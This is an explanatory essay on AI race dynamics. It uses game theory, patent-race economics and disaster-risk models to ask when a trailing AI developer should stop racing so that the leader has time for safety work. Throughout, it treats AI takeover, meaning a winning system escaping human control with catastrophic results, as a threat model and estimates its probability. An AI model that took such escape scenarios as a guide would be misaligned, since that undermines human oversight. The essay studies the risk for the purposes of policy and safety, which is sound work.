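# When a trailing AI developer should stop racing: the conditions for a slowdown that starts from behind

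## Leaders, laggards and the question of who should slow down first

An AI race is a competition among companies or governments to build very powerful artificial intelligence before their rivals do. The best-known competitors are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among companies, and the United States and China among countries. The developer with the most capable AI at a given time is the leader, and any developer behind it is a laggard, or a "follower" in many formal models.

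Racing leaves less time to make AI safe, so a good deal of writing about AI is about how to slow such a race. Most proposals call for the leader to slow down, or for all developers to agree to slow down together. In a less familiar proposal, the pause from behind, a laggard stops racing and credibly shows the leader that it has stopped, hoping the leader will then take more time over safety. This looks like surrender, and the reasons for considering it depend on what the racers hope to win and what they fear.

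### The prize and the danger

This race is unusual because its goal is superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every kind of mental work. Many who want to race toward it believe that the first to build it would gain a decisive advantage, a capability lead large enough to control the outcome for everyone else. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine the military form of this belief and find that it depends on two conditions. The AI would have to bring a sudden jump in military power, because rivals could match a gradual gain or step in to stop it. It would also have to defeat existing deterrents, because a country that can still threaten nuclear retaliation is not at its enemy's mercy, however capable the enemy's AI is.

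Takeover risk is the probability that the winning AI escapes human control with catastrophic results. Nobody has a reliable estimate, but some of the people closest to the work think it is high. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10 percent, as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

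Katzke and Futerman take no position on the size of the risk, but they argue that it grows with the advantage at stake. A system able to overpower the world's armies would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. A decisive advantage requires a sudden jump in capability, which is also when control would be hardest, because methods that worked on weaker systems might fail and there would be little time to devise others. A close race makes this worse by drawing resources away from control research. This argument depends on the assumption of a sudden jump. If AI spreads gradually through economies, as industrial machinery did, coming first matters less, and the case for racing weakens too.

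### Pausing, slowing down and pacing

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) define some of these terms precisely in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, each of two firms picks a speed between zero and one at every moment, where one is full racing speed and zero is a pause. In ordinary speech, a slowdown is any drop in speed short of a pause. A paused firm keeps its capability and can restart at any time. Safety research and institutions advance at a steady rate, slower than full racing speed, and disaster becomes possible once the more capable firm's AI gets ahead of them.

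Pacing means advancing AI capability no faster than safety work and institutions can keep up with. In the model, firms that keep capability exactly at the safe limit run no risk, but a pause that starts late leaves some. If the best AI is already two units beyond what is safe, and safety work covers half a unit a year, some danger remains for four years even if development stops completely.

Proposals for slowing AI development differ in scope. In March 2023 more than 1,100 people, including Elon Musk, signed an open letter calling for a six-month halt to the development of advanced systems, as Kahn (2023) reported in Fortune. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, later called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public supports building it. The Center for AI Safety reported that this later call had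 over 50,000 signatures.

Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, proposes something milder in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He would let training continue, provided that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models and that outside evaluators confirm that they have. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. One can doubt that timing and still accept his underlying point that a slowdown is only as useful as the safety research done during it.

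### Why people call the race a prisoner's dilemma

Who should slow down became a practical question in 2026. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Fortune, 2026). In September, the heads of OpenAI, Google and xAI backed Amodei's call within a day. But *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (Martin, 2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wanted to slow down without some assurance that the other would not exploit it. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, argued that America could not pause because China would not.

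Martin calls this a kind of prisoner's dilemma, a phrase already used in the headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game in 1950 at RAND, an American research institute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* credits the story about prisoners to the mathematician Albert Tucker. Police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither talked than if both did.

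The online essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* puts the AI race into this form in a simple way. Two developers each choose to race or to pause. If neither builds superintelligence, both get 0. Suppose that winning with an AI that stays under control is worth 10, and that losing to such an AI is worth −10. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. The risk of takeover is 20 percent and, for now, a takeover is assumed to be as bad for each side as losing. A developer that races alone then has an 80 percent chance of gaining 10 and a 20 percent chance of losing 10, for an average of 6. The other cells follow in the same way, with Developer 1's payoff first.

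| | Developer 2 pauses | Developer 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer 1 pauses** | 0, 0 | −10, 6 |
| **Developer 1 races** | 6, −10 | −2, −2 |

Developer 1 does better by racing whatever Developer 2 does. It gets 6 instead of 0 if Developer 2 pauses, and −2 instead of −10 if Developer 2 races. Developer 2 reasons the same way, so both race and get −2 each, when they would each have got 0 if both had paused.

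Katzke and Futerman point out that a state which cares above all about its own survival has little reason to distinguish between an AI takeover and defeat by a rival. In their example, the US government sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the US holds back. A government that considers the two outcomes equally bad would choose to build.

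### What changes when disaster is worse than losing

Now change one payoff. Losing still costs 10, but a takeover costs 100, and it costs winner and loser the same.

| | Developer 2 pauses | Developer 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer 1 pauses** | 0, 0 | −28, −12 |
| **Developer 1 races** | −12, −28 | −20, −20 |

If Developer 2 pauses, Developer 1's best reply is now to pause too, because racing alone brings −12 instead of 0. If Developer 2 races, the best reply is still to race. Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt, a trust dilemma or a coordination game. It has two stable outcomes, one with both pausing and one with both racing. Each side prefers that both pause, but will pause only if it expects the other to.

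The disaster has to be a good deal worse than losing before this happens. If its harm were 20, racing alone would still have a payoff of 4, and the game would remain a prisoner's dilemma. The game changes when takeover risk exceeds W / (W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm from the disaster. With a risk of 20 percent, the disaster must be more than four times as bad as victory is good. If it is nine times as bad, the risk threshold falls to 10 percent, and if it is ninety-nine times as bad, to 1 percent.

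A lot depends on W, and people may disagree about it for personal reasons. A commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* observed that getting superintelligence quickly could decide whether an individual decision-maker dies of old age or lives more or less forever. Someone who believes that will set W very high.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, draw the same distinction using a different model. It has two countries, one of which is certain to develop artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. First place is worth A and second place B. A country that stays cautious while the other accelerates comes first with probability x, less than one half, and if either accelerates, both bear a shared cost c. The race is a prisoner's dilemma as long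 as (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. If first place is worth 10, second place is worth 2 and the cautious country has a one-in-four chance of coming first, the left side is 2, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma when the shared cost is 1 but not when it is 4.

Neither model gives a developer any reason to pause once it is sure that its rival will race. In the right-hand column of both tables, racing beats pausing by 8. Making the disaster ten times worse does not change this, because the risk is 20 percent whether one developer races or two. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a similar but much more pessimistic argument that a catastrophe that strikes winner and loser alike does not affect the comparison between winning and losing, so rivals race as if it were not there, however large it is. This is right for a developer that expects its rival to race regardless,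 but it fails in the left-hand column, where pausing means that nobody builds the dangerous system. A developer has some influence over which column it is in. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing makes the opponent more likely to race too.

### Who stops first

In both tables, the developers are equals who choose at the same moment. Real developers are at different distances from the goal, and the order in which they stop matters.

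If all the developers stop together, they land in the top left cell of the table, where everyone gets 0. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* describes what the more careful advocates of a joint slowdown want. Agreed risk thresholds would trigger the slowdown, it would cover only the most capable systems, and the few developers able to build them would be open to verification. The article's political objection is that states that associate AI with survival and military advantage may not trust one another enough to agree.

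A leader that stops alone holds back the world's most advanced AI only until another developer passes it, so the length of its lead limits how long it can wait. The laggard has a strong incentive to use that time to catch up. In the pacing strategies that Fudenberg and Koh study, the leader waits at a chosen distance beyond the safety line while the follower races. Once the follower catches up, both hold back, provided that their AI is not already too far beyond that line.

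When the laggard stops first, this does not directly affect the most advanced AI, which the leader has. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, risk depends only on the more capable firm, so a laggard's pause can reduce risk only by changing what the leader does next. But the laggard gives up less than a leader would, since what it loses is a chance of overtaking the leader.

Under the second table's payoffs, a laggard with no such chance has an expected result of −28 whether it races or pauses. If it pauses and the leader uses the extra room to cut takeover risk from 20 to 10 percent, the laggard's expected result improves to −19. It still loses, but the winning AI is more likely to be under someone's control. In the first table, a takeover is no worse than defeat, so the same pause would not improve the laggard's result. Modellers use the word "enmity" for how bad a rival's victory is for the loser,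 compared with a disaster that harms both.

A laggard that might still win needs more in return for pausing. If its pause led the leader to cut takeover risk only from 20 to 18 percent, the laggard would do better to keep racing if its chance of coming first were above about one in nine.

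## The argument for pausing from behind and its seven conditions

In November 2025, a writer on an online forum set out the argument for pausing from behind. It begins with a trailing developer that is sure to lose the race but could give the leader time to make its AI safer by stopping. Likewise, if the leader is going to win whatever happens, it might as well win with a lower risk of losing control of its AI.

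The model has two developers and a finish line. The developer that crosses first either gains complete control of the world or loses control of its AI, which then kills everyone. The longer the leader pauses before crossing, the less likely it is to lose control. One assumption is that each developer can judge its own conditions accurately, though neither needs to know whether the other's conditions hold.

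### The laggard's conditions

The author concludes that stopping is the laggard's best move if four things are true:

1. The laggard cannot catch up and reach superintelligence first while both developers keep to their current speeds.
2. The leader will not slow down out of caution, or at least not by enough for the laggard to overtake it.
3. The laggard would rather lose and survive under the leader than see an AI takeover.
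4. Some threshold of capability gives a decisive advantage, so the first developer to reach it controls the world and there is no prize for coming second.

The first two conditions leave the laggard with no chance of winning. The author admits that real races are messier and that a laggard close behind might catch up with some luck.

The preference for survival depends on how the leader would treat everyone else. If a laggard thinks the leader is so evil that even an AI takeover would be better, it will want to race as hard as possible. The author does not rule out that it could be right.

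The last condition is that finishing second brings no benefit. If AI improves gradually and defence is easier than attack, a second-best superintelligence could still protect its owner, so a trailing developer would have good reason to keep building one.

### The leader's conditions

Once the laggard has stopped, the leader does best to pause too if three more things are true:

1. The leader would know if the laggard started again.
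2. If the laggard did start again and the leader followed, the laggard could not catch up with current methods.
3. No new technical approach will appear during the pause that gives the laggard even a small chance of catching up.

The leader can then wait without risking first place. It restarts if the laggard does, or when it thinks more waiting would make little difference to safety. How long it waits depends on how many months it will give up for a given reduction in risk. With more than two developers, everyone behind the leader would have to stop, which is harder to arrange.

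The author notes that this could go wrong if the leader discovers during the pause that its AI is far more dangerous than it thought, and refuses to restart even when the laggard does. But the author argues that a rational leader cannot expect this to happen, because anyone who expects to be more worried later should already be more worried now.

That is true of the leader's average estimate, but a pause could still change what the leader does. Suppose the leader puts takeover risk at 30 percent. It thinks there is a three-in-four chance that a pause will reveal a risk of 15 percent, and a one-in-four chance that it will reveal a risk of 75 percent. The average is still 30 percent, but learning that the risk is 75 percent could make the leader unwilling to restart. A laggard that has not learned this could then overtake it. So before it pauses, the leader has to ask itself whether it really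 would restart.

### When the laggard still has a chance of winning

The author argues that a laggard need not expect the leader to pause, because even a small chance of a pause is better than none. The laggard also need not think that takeover risk is high, or that a pause would reduce it by much, because a developer that is bound to lose should prefer to lose with a slightly lower chance of disaster.

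Both claims are right if all four of the laggard's conditions hold completely and it loses nothing by stopping. The author accepts that in practice the conditions may only be likely to hold, and that stopping may still be best if they are likely enough. A simple calculation, not part of the original argument, gives an idea of how likely they need to be.

Suppose the laggard values winning at W, losing to a leader whose AI stays under control at L, and a takeover at 0. The takeover risk is Y, whoever wins. The laggard has a probability w of winning if it races and no chance if it stops. If it stops, the leader pauses in response with probability p, and that pause lowers the takeover risk by X.

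A laggard that races can expect

(1 − Y) × (wW + (1 − w)L)

and a laggard that stops can expect

(1 − Y + pX) × L.

Stopping is therefore better when

w < pXL / ((1 − Y)(W − L)).

Suppose takeover risk is 30 percent (Y = 0.3), a pause by the leader would cut it by 10 percentage points (X = 0.1), and the leader has a 50 percent chance of pausing (p = 0.5). Suppose also that losing safely is worth half as much as winning (L = 0.5, W = 1). The laggard should then stop if its chance of winning is below about 7 percent. If losing safely is worth a fifth as much as winning, the threshold falls to about 2 percent.

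When the laggard has no chance of winning (w = 0), any positive values of p, X and L are enough, which is why the author could leave them out. If the laggard has some chance of winning, their sizes all matter. Halving the leader's chance of pausing, for example, halves the limit. The size of the takeover risk also matters, because a pause cannot remove more risk than there is.

People who work on these dangers disagree widely about their size. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on threats to humanity's survival estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 for the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*. The median answer was 25 percent, the middle half of the answers lay between 14 and 50 percent, and the full range was 5 to 95 percent. These answers supply a range of values to try for Y, but they are a poor guide to its true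 value because the question did not single out AI as the cause and people who attend such a summit already take these risks seriously.

The table below shows the highest chance of winning at which a laggard should still stop, assuming that the leader's pause would remove a third of the takeover risk and that the leader has a 50% chance of pausing.

| Takeover risk | Losing safely is worth 20% of winning | Losing safely is worth 50% of winning | Losing safely is worth 80% of winning |
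|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 3.5% |
| 14% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 11% |
| 25% | 1.4% | 5.6% | 22% |
| 50% | 4.2% | 17% | 67% |

A laggard that has a 4 percent chance of winning and values losing safely half as much as winning should race if it puts takeover risk at 14 percent, but stop if it puts it at 25 percent. Two people at the same summit could therefore give this laggard opposite advice even if they disagreed only about the size of the risk.

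How bad it would be to lose matters just as much. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, asks whether foreign values would lead to a much worse future than local ones, since any group of humans with a vast intelligence at its disposal might build something like a utopia. Someone who thinks the difference is small belongs near the right of the table. But many people who worry about AI also worry about what a human winner would do with it. In the summit survey, 73 percent wanted more effort put into preventing people from using AI to take over, for example by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. Someone who fears this from the leader belongs on the left of the table, or beyond its left edge if they expect the leader's victory to be worse than a takeover by AI.

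The condition that second place is worth nothing has to be very nearly true, because even a small reward for finishing second can make racing the better choice. In the example with a limit of 7 percent, a laggard with no chance of winning has an expected payoff of 0.35 if it races and 0.375 if it stops. If finishing second with a powerful AI of its own is better than finishing second without one by just 4 percent of the value of a win, the laggard should keep racing. A company that stops may also lose customers, investors and staff long before anyone builds superintelligence.

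The leader has more room for error than the laggard. Suppose the laggard has stopped and the leader is sure to win if it carries on. If the leader pauses, there is some chance that a rival that has done no extra safety work will overtake it. With the same numbers, the leader should pause if that chance is below about 22 percent, or 15 percent if losing is worth only a fifth of winning. The leader has more room because it decides for itself whether the pause happens and still expects to win afterwards, while the laggard gives up its chance of winning for a pause that may never happen.

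### The paradox of the cautious leader

The argument works only if the leader cares enough about safety to pause when nobody is chasing it, but will not slow down much while being chased. A reckless leader meets the laggard's conditions, but the laggard achieves little by stopping because the leader will probably keep racing anyway. A very cautious leader may slow down even while being chased, which gives the laggard a chance to overtake it.

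A leader's caution can give the laggard a reason to keep racing. Suppose the leader has a 20 percent chance of pausing in reply, and the laggard has a 2 percent chance of beating it. With the other numbers as in the first example, the limit is about 3 percent, so the laggard should stop. Now suppose the leader is more cautious. Its chance of pausing in reply is 50 percent, but it also takes more care during the race, which raises the laggard's chance of beating it to 10 percent. The limit rises only to 7 percent, so the laggard should race.

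A cautious leader may pause whether or not the laggard stops. If the leader has a 30 percent chance of pausing anyway, and the laggard's decision to stop raises that to 50 percent, only the extra 20 percentage points are due to the laggard.

The argument might still apply to some leaders. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a rough plan for a responsible company that is one to twelve months ahead of its competitors. The company will slow down for several months to reduce takeover risk, although it is inclined to press on and accept considerable danger to win. By default, it stops making its AI more capable at about the point where AI could automate both AI research and safety research. It then uses most of its lead for safety work, keeping a little in reserve because the work will still be difficult afterwards. Even so, a takeover is "arguably the most likely outcome",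 because the company has so little time.

A pause from behind would help a leader that is willing to stop but not to let others pass it. Competitors may force it to restart before the safety work is finished. If they stopped too, it could wait longer.

The same plan includes an option called "self immolation", in which the leader stops, lets competitors overtake it, puts all its resources into safety, and offers the results to whoever is then in front. A laggard that expected this could no longer assume that the leader would stay ahead. The plan describes the option as politically unlikely because chief executives will push to keep their lead. The condition that the leader will not slow down enough to be overtaken may hold quite often, but only because of this reluctance.

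Axios reported in September 2026 that AI executives say they cannot safely slow down alone. If they mean it, competition is part of what keeps them from slowing down, and a rival that stopped could make a difference. But a leading developer can say this without committing to anything, and if it has several competitors, it can always point to another one that has not stopped.

### Who pays for a mistaken pause

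A developer may pause against its own interests because it wrongly believes that its conditions hold. The author calls this a false positive and describes the resulting fall in takeover risk as free.

A laggard that stops by mistake makes itself worse off. In the first example, suppose that the laggard's chance of winning was really 20 percent. Stopping lowers its expected payoff from 0.42 to 0.375. If the leader has the same values, the leader's expected payoff rises from 0.63 to 0.75. The average takeover risk falls from 30 to 25 percent, which is good for everybody else.

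Other people can lose too if the laggard was the more careful of the two. An essay in TIME describes the worry that if a safer lab pauses, a more reckless one may decide the future. Suppose the laggard has a 20 percent chance of winning, and the takeover risk would be 15 percent from its AI and 30 percent from the leader's. If both race, the overall risk is 27 percent. If the laggard stops, and there is a 20 percent chance that the leader responds with a pause that cuts its own risk to 20 percent, the overall risk rises slightly, to 28 percent, and the laggard has given up its chance of winning.

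A leader can make the same kind of mistake. It might pause because it believes nobody can catch up, then lose the race to a rival that hasn't done the extra safety work. The leader's own safety work may then do nothing to make the winning AI safer.

Pausing from behind could also concentrate power. If the leader wins and keeps control of its AI, it will have even less competition, and people outside that company or country may have little say in what it does next. The author recognises that improving the leader's conditions makes this concentration more likely, but thinks it matters little in the desperate situations the strategy is meant for, because power would already be about as concentrated as it could be. That may be true if one developer is certain to gain a decisive advantage. But if the laggard has misjudged its position, stopping could create the concentration of power it thought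 was inevitable.

The opposite error, a false negative, happens when the conditions hold but the developer does not believe it and keeps racing. A developer may make this error because it sees everyone else racing. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) imagines cities that race to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers. A city cannot learn whether this is wise just by seeing its neighbours do it.

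Better information could correct such an error, but a laggard has good reason to doubt a leader that calls the race hopeless, because the leader gains if the laggard gives up. The author concludes that only hard-to-fake evidence would work, and warns that deceiving a laggard into stopping could destroy the trust needed to persuade it later.

Developers can also change the conditions. A leader can race faster to put itself out of reach, but this makes the world more dangerous if the laggard does not stop. It would be safer for the leader to show that it will treat everyone well if it wins, so that the laggard has less to fear from losing. The laggard can let the leader inspect its work and can give up some of the means to restart quickly. The leader and its allies can hold the laggard back without its consent, for instance by restricting its access to computer chips.

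### Why the author withdrew most of the argument

On 24 May 2026 the author added a note to one copy of the post to say they now mostly disagreed with it. Their reasons were that AI progress might not be smooth enough for events to unfold this way, and that a short pause did not seem nearly long enough to solve alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. They thought someone might be able to fix the post's model, but that it was probably not worth the effort.

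The first reason concerns takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A sudden takeoff would leave little time to devise new safety methods. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* points out that it would also leave people little time to coordinate once they saw the danger.

A single discovery that produces a large jump in capability could also put the laggard ahead, so the laggard can no longer be sure of losing. Nor can the leader be sure that a laggard that restarts will stay behind, or that no new approach will appear during the pause. Seeing the laggard restart is less useful to the leader if the laggard could finish before the leader has time to react.

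One condition is that the first developer to reach a threshold controls the world. This requires a sudden jump in AI progress, because if progress were gradual, coming second would still be valuable. The seven conditions are easiest to satisfy together if progress is predictable right up to the threshold and very sudden after it. This could happen if, for example, AI advances steadily until it can do AI research by itself, but the leader would have to recognise the threshold and pause just before reaching it.

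The difficulty of alignment lowers X, the amount of risk that the leader's pause removes, without breaking any of the seven conditions. A laggard with no chance of winning should still stop, even if the benefit is tiny. But if the pause in the first example removed only 1 percentage point of risk instead of 10, the highest chance of winning at which a laggard should stop would fall from about 7 percent to 0.7 percent, and hardly any developer could be that sure of losing.

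How much a pause achieves probably depends a lot on its length. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher thinks alignment is probably solvable, but not in three months. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, puts takeover risk at 7 percent if strong international cooperation allows ten years of safety work, and at 75 percent if developers make almost no dedicated effort. A leading company working alone would have only its lead of two to nine months for this work. These estimates are Greenblatt's own judgements, and the 7 and 75 percent scenarios differ in effort and political support as well as in time.

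Kokotajlo and five co-authors want a much longer delay, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. In the scenario they recommend, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the US and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

A pause from behind could in principle give a leader more time than its lead alone allows, because the leader can wait for as long as the laggard stays stopped. But a longer pause gives the laggard more time to restart in secret and everyone more time to find a new approach. If there were a 5 percent chance each year of a discovery that let a rival overtake the leader, the chance over ten years would be about 40 percent. Even if a ten-year pause cut takeover risk from 30 to 7 percent, the leader in the earlier example would only about break even.

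The 5 percent is invented, and nobody knows the real figure. A commenter on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* noted that people had worked on brain-like designs for quite a while without success, which suggests that such breakthroughs are hard, but added that advances in neuroscience might make them easier.

The author's note recommends Grace's 2022 essay as a related and much better argument. Grace's argument does not require the trailing developer to be certain of losing, or the leader to pause. In one of her models, two developers split their effort between AI capabilities and safety, and each gets half the benefit of the other's safety work. One developer puts all its effort into capabilities. The other starts with an even chance of coming first and would have no chance if it worked only on safety. AI built without enough safety work has just a 7 percent chance of causing doom,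 and a further 7 percent chance of locking in a mediocre future.

In the model, the second developer does best by working only on safety, even though the situation appears to favor racing. Its research takes the rival halfway to full safety, which is worth more than the chance of winning that it gives up. Grace warns that the models are flawed and that many plausible adjustments to the numbers change the answer.

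A laggard that follows this example would stop racing, move its researchers to safety work, and give the results to the leader, which could benefit from them without slowing down. The results would help only if the leader used them. The alignment roadmap raises the same doubt about a leader that steps aside and hands its methods to competitors, who might well fail to apply them properly. It also warns developers to be careful with this objection, which gives them a convenient reason to keep racing.

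## Models in which the trailing rival gives up, waits or gambles

The case for pausing from behind starts with a trailing developer that expects to lose. Economists have studied competitors in that position since the early 1980s, using models of patent races, in which companies pay for research and the first to make a discovery takes most of the reward. These models leave out any danger of catastrophe, but they explain when falling behind makes a company stop trying. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which models AI companies racing under a common danger, builds on several of them.

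### How a small lead can end a race

In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) describe a race that a head start of any size can decide. Two companies pay the same running cost for research, and each company's chance of making the discovery grows with its experience. One company alone would make a profit, but if both stayed to the end, both would expect a loss. The company that starts later can still win by luck, but it cannot become the favourite while the leader keeps working.

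In this model the follower drops out at once. A company with enough experience can expect to profit from staying in even if its rival stays too. The leader reaches that point first and will not leave after that. The follower, still short of that point, would lose money by continuing and would have to quit. Because it can foresee this, it has no reason to spend anything on research in the meantime. Threatening to stay in regardless would not help, because the leader knows that the follower would hurt itself by carrying out the threat.

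In the patent race, the follower gives up even if its chance of winning is nearly as good as the leader's. The forum argument has a much stricter condition, that the laggard has no chance of winning at all. But the follower in the patent race leaves to save money, so if the prize is so large that both companies can expect to profit from staying, neither has a reason to leave. A developer that thinks superintelligence would bring control of the world might be willing to spend almost anything on research.

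Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Competition affects the winner, if at all, only in the first stage of the race. The competitor that starts nearest the finish does not always win, because the outcome also depends on how much each competitor values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it makes progress. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, compares such a leader to the front boat in a sailing race, which can block the wind of the boats behind and needs no extra sail.

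If an AI leader were already this secure, a pause by the trailing developer would achieve little, because pressure from that developer would not be making the leader hurry.

### What keeps a follower in the race

A follower has a reason to continue if it could jump ahead. Fudenberg and colleagues show this with a model that divides research into two stages, a preliminary invention and then a finished design. A less experienced company might get lucky and make the preliminary invention first, which would make it the favourite and might lead its rival to drop out. Depending on the costs, the follower may give up immediately, stay in throughout, or work until a certain date and leave if neither company has finished the first stage by then. The equivalent in AI would be a new technical approach that puts a trailing developer in front.

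Secrecy can also keep a follower going. In another of their models, companies choose between a single step and a more expensive double step, and each sees the other's choice only afterwards. Suppose the prize is worth 10, a single step costs 1 and a double step costs 3. The leader is one step from the finish and the follower is two steps away. If the leader always took a single step, the follower could draw level with a double step. The follower would quit if the leader always took a double step, but then the leader would have wasted the extra money.

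Both companies therefore have to be unpredictable. With these numbers, the leader takes the double step 40 percent of the time, and so does the follower, which otherwise quits. The follower draws level 24 percent of the time and wins half of those ties. On average, its winnings only cover its costs, so it gains nothing by trying. A follower two or more steps behind always quits, however big the prize. The sooner companies see each other's progress, the smaller the lead that makes a follower quit. Secrecy also matters in newer models of AI races, including the one by Fudenberg and Koh.

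Once the follower has left, the leader goes back to single steps. A pause from behind is meant to bring about a similar response, but this leader slows down only to save money and never stops.

Other models suggest that a leader eases off even when the follower only falls further behind. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), luck affects each competitor's progress. The leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap narrows. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) found the same pattern in a two-stage patent race. A follower that wants the leader to ease off would therefore do well to let the gap widen, though in these models the follower usually keeps racing with less effort.

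### Why challengers may try harder

Other economists expected followers to do more research than leaders. In *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, Reinganum (1984) treated the outcome of research as uncertain and concluded that the incumbent invests less than the challenger. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery had argued the opposite in 1982. They assumed that whoever spent most would get the patent, and concluded that a monopolist would outspend any challenger because it had a monopoly to protect.

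An incumbent gains less than a challenger from inventing a product that replaces its own, which economists call the replacement effect. Suppose a new product would earn 10 and make the old one worthless. An incumbent that already earns 6 from the old product would gain only 4 by inventing the new one, while a challenger that earns nothing would gain the full 10. *Innovation and Industry Evolution* (Reinganum, 1985) models companies competing for a series of inventions, each better than the last, and finds that a more inventive challenger soon replaces the leader.

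Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, found that companies trailing the leader in the computer disk drive industry innovated more, as Reinganum's work predicts. One industry cannot settle the question, and Gilbert points out that the theory depends on its assumptions. If the old product can still compete well with the new one, a monopolist may invest more than twice as much as a newcomer. Reinganum's models also assume that past research gives a company no advantage. But when Doraszelski let past research help, his simulations still produced followers that worked harder, because a leader can rely on what it already knows and do less.

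AI companies compete for the next product as well as for superintelligence, so a trailing company may work harder than the leader because it has less existing business to lose. Models in which the trailing company gives up fit AI better if reaching one final threshold matters far more than all the sales along the way.

### A race in which either side can cause a disaster

The working paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) adds the risk of a shared disaster. Two states compete to be the first to use a technology successfully, which would give the winner a decisive military or political advantage. Each has a knowledge level from 1 to 3, visible to both. In each round, a state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up one level.

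Each state then decides whether to wait or deploy the technology. A state at level 1 has only the level 1 version, which it does not yet understand well. A state at level 2 can deploy the most powerful version it can build, or a level 1 version that is less likely to succeed but that it understands better. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can no longer fail or cause a disaster.

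The table shows the possible results of a single attempt when the most powerful version has a 15 percent chance of causing a disaster. The other values are those Stafford and colleagues use in their charts.

| Attempt | Wins | Causes a disaster | Nothing happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader at level 2, level 2 version | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Leader at level 2, level 1 version | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| Laggard at level 1, level 1 version | 35% | 15% | 50% |

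If both deploy in the same round, the state with the more powerful version goes first. The other gets its turn only if nothing happens. If the versions are equally powerful, the order is random.

Winning is worth 0, losing is worth −e, and a disaster is worth −1 to both sides. Here e is enmity, which lies between 0 and 1, so a disaster is always worse than losing. If enmity is 0.3, a disaster is more than three times as bad as losing. The earlier calculations about pausing set winning at 1 and a takeover at 0. On that scale, enmity is 1 minus the value of losing safely, so a laggard that values losing safely half as much as winning has an enmity of 0.5.

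### When the laggard waits and when it gambles

The laggard's choice depends mainly on its enmity and on how well the level 1 version works. It will not deploy while behind if that version has little chance of winning, however much it hates the leader. It also will not deploy if it hardly minds losing, however good the technology is. A capable laggard with moderate enmity also waits, and deploys only if it catches up, when it can use the same version more safely.

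A capable laggard with high enmity cuts corners by deploying the level 1 version before understanding it, because this is its best chance of winning before the leader finishes. The leader may then deploy a riskier version too, partly to win before the laggard causes a disaster. If this laggard catches up, the shared risk falls, because the laggard can get the same performance from a version it understands better and has less reason to be desperate. If a laggard that waits catches up, the shared risk rises, because two states are then willing to deploy.

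At very low enmity, nobody deploys until the technology is completely safe. Suppose two states are both at level 2. If both wait, each has an even chance of losing, so its expected loss is e/2, where e is enmity. If a cautious attempt with the level 1 version has probability a of ending the race and probability d of causing a disaster, making one such attempt is worthwhile only if ae/2 is greater than d. When a is 20 percent and d is 1 percent, states with an enmity of 0.1 or less will wait.

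These results describe the safest stable outcome in each case, and states that fail to coordinate could do worse. Stafford and colleagues found similar patterns when they added more competitors, when a disaster harmed only the state that caused it, and when even level 3 was not perfectly safe. Real people who fall behind in a simplified AI race also tend to take more risks, according to *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026).

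### Why safer technology can raise the total risk

Stafford and colleagues show that making the technology safer can make the race more dangerous, because states may respond by taking bigger risks. They call this risk compensation.

In their example with an enmity of 0.3, the states' behaviour changes at two levels of risk. The left-hand column below gives this risk, which is the chance of a disaster each time a state deploys the most powerful version it can. The right-hand column, calculated from the same settings, gives the chance that the race ends in disaster if one state starts ahead.

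| Risk per full deployment | Leader | Laggard | Both, if the laggard catches up | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 17% | Deploys fully | Deploys fully | Deploy fully | Up to 18% |
| About 17% to 20% | Deploys cautiously | Waits | Deploy fully | 9% to 10% |
| Above about 20% | Waits | Waits | Deploy cautiously | About 4% |

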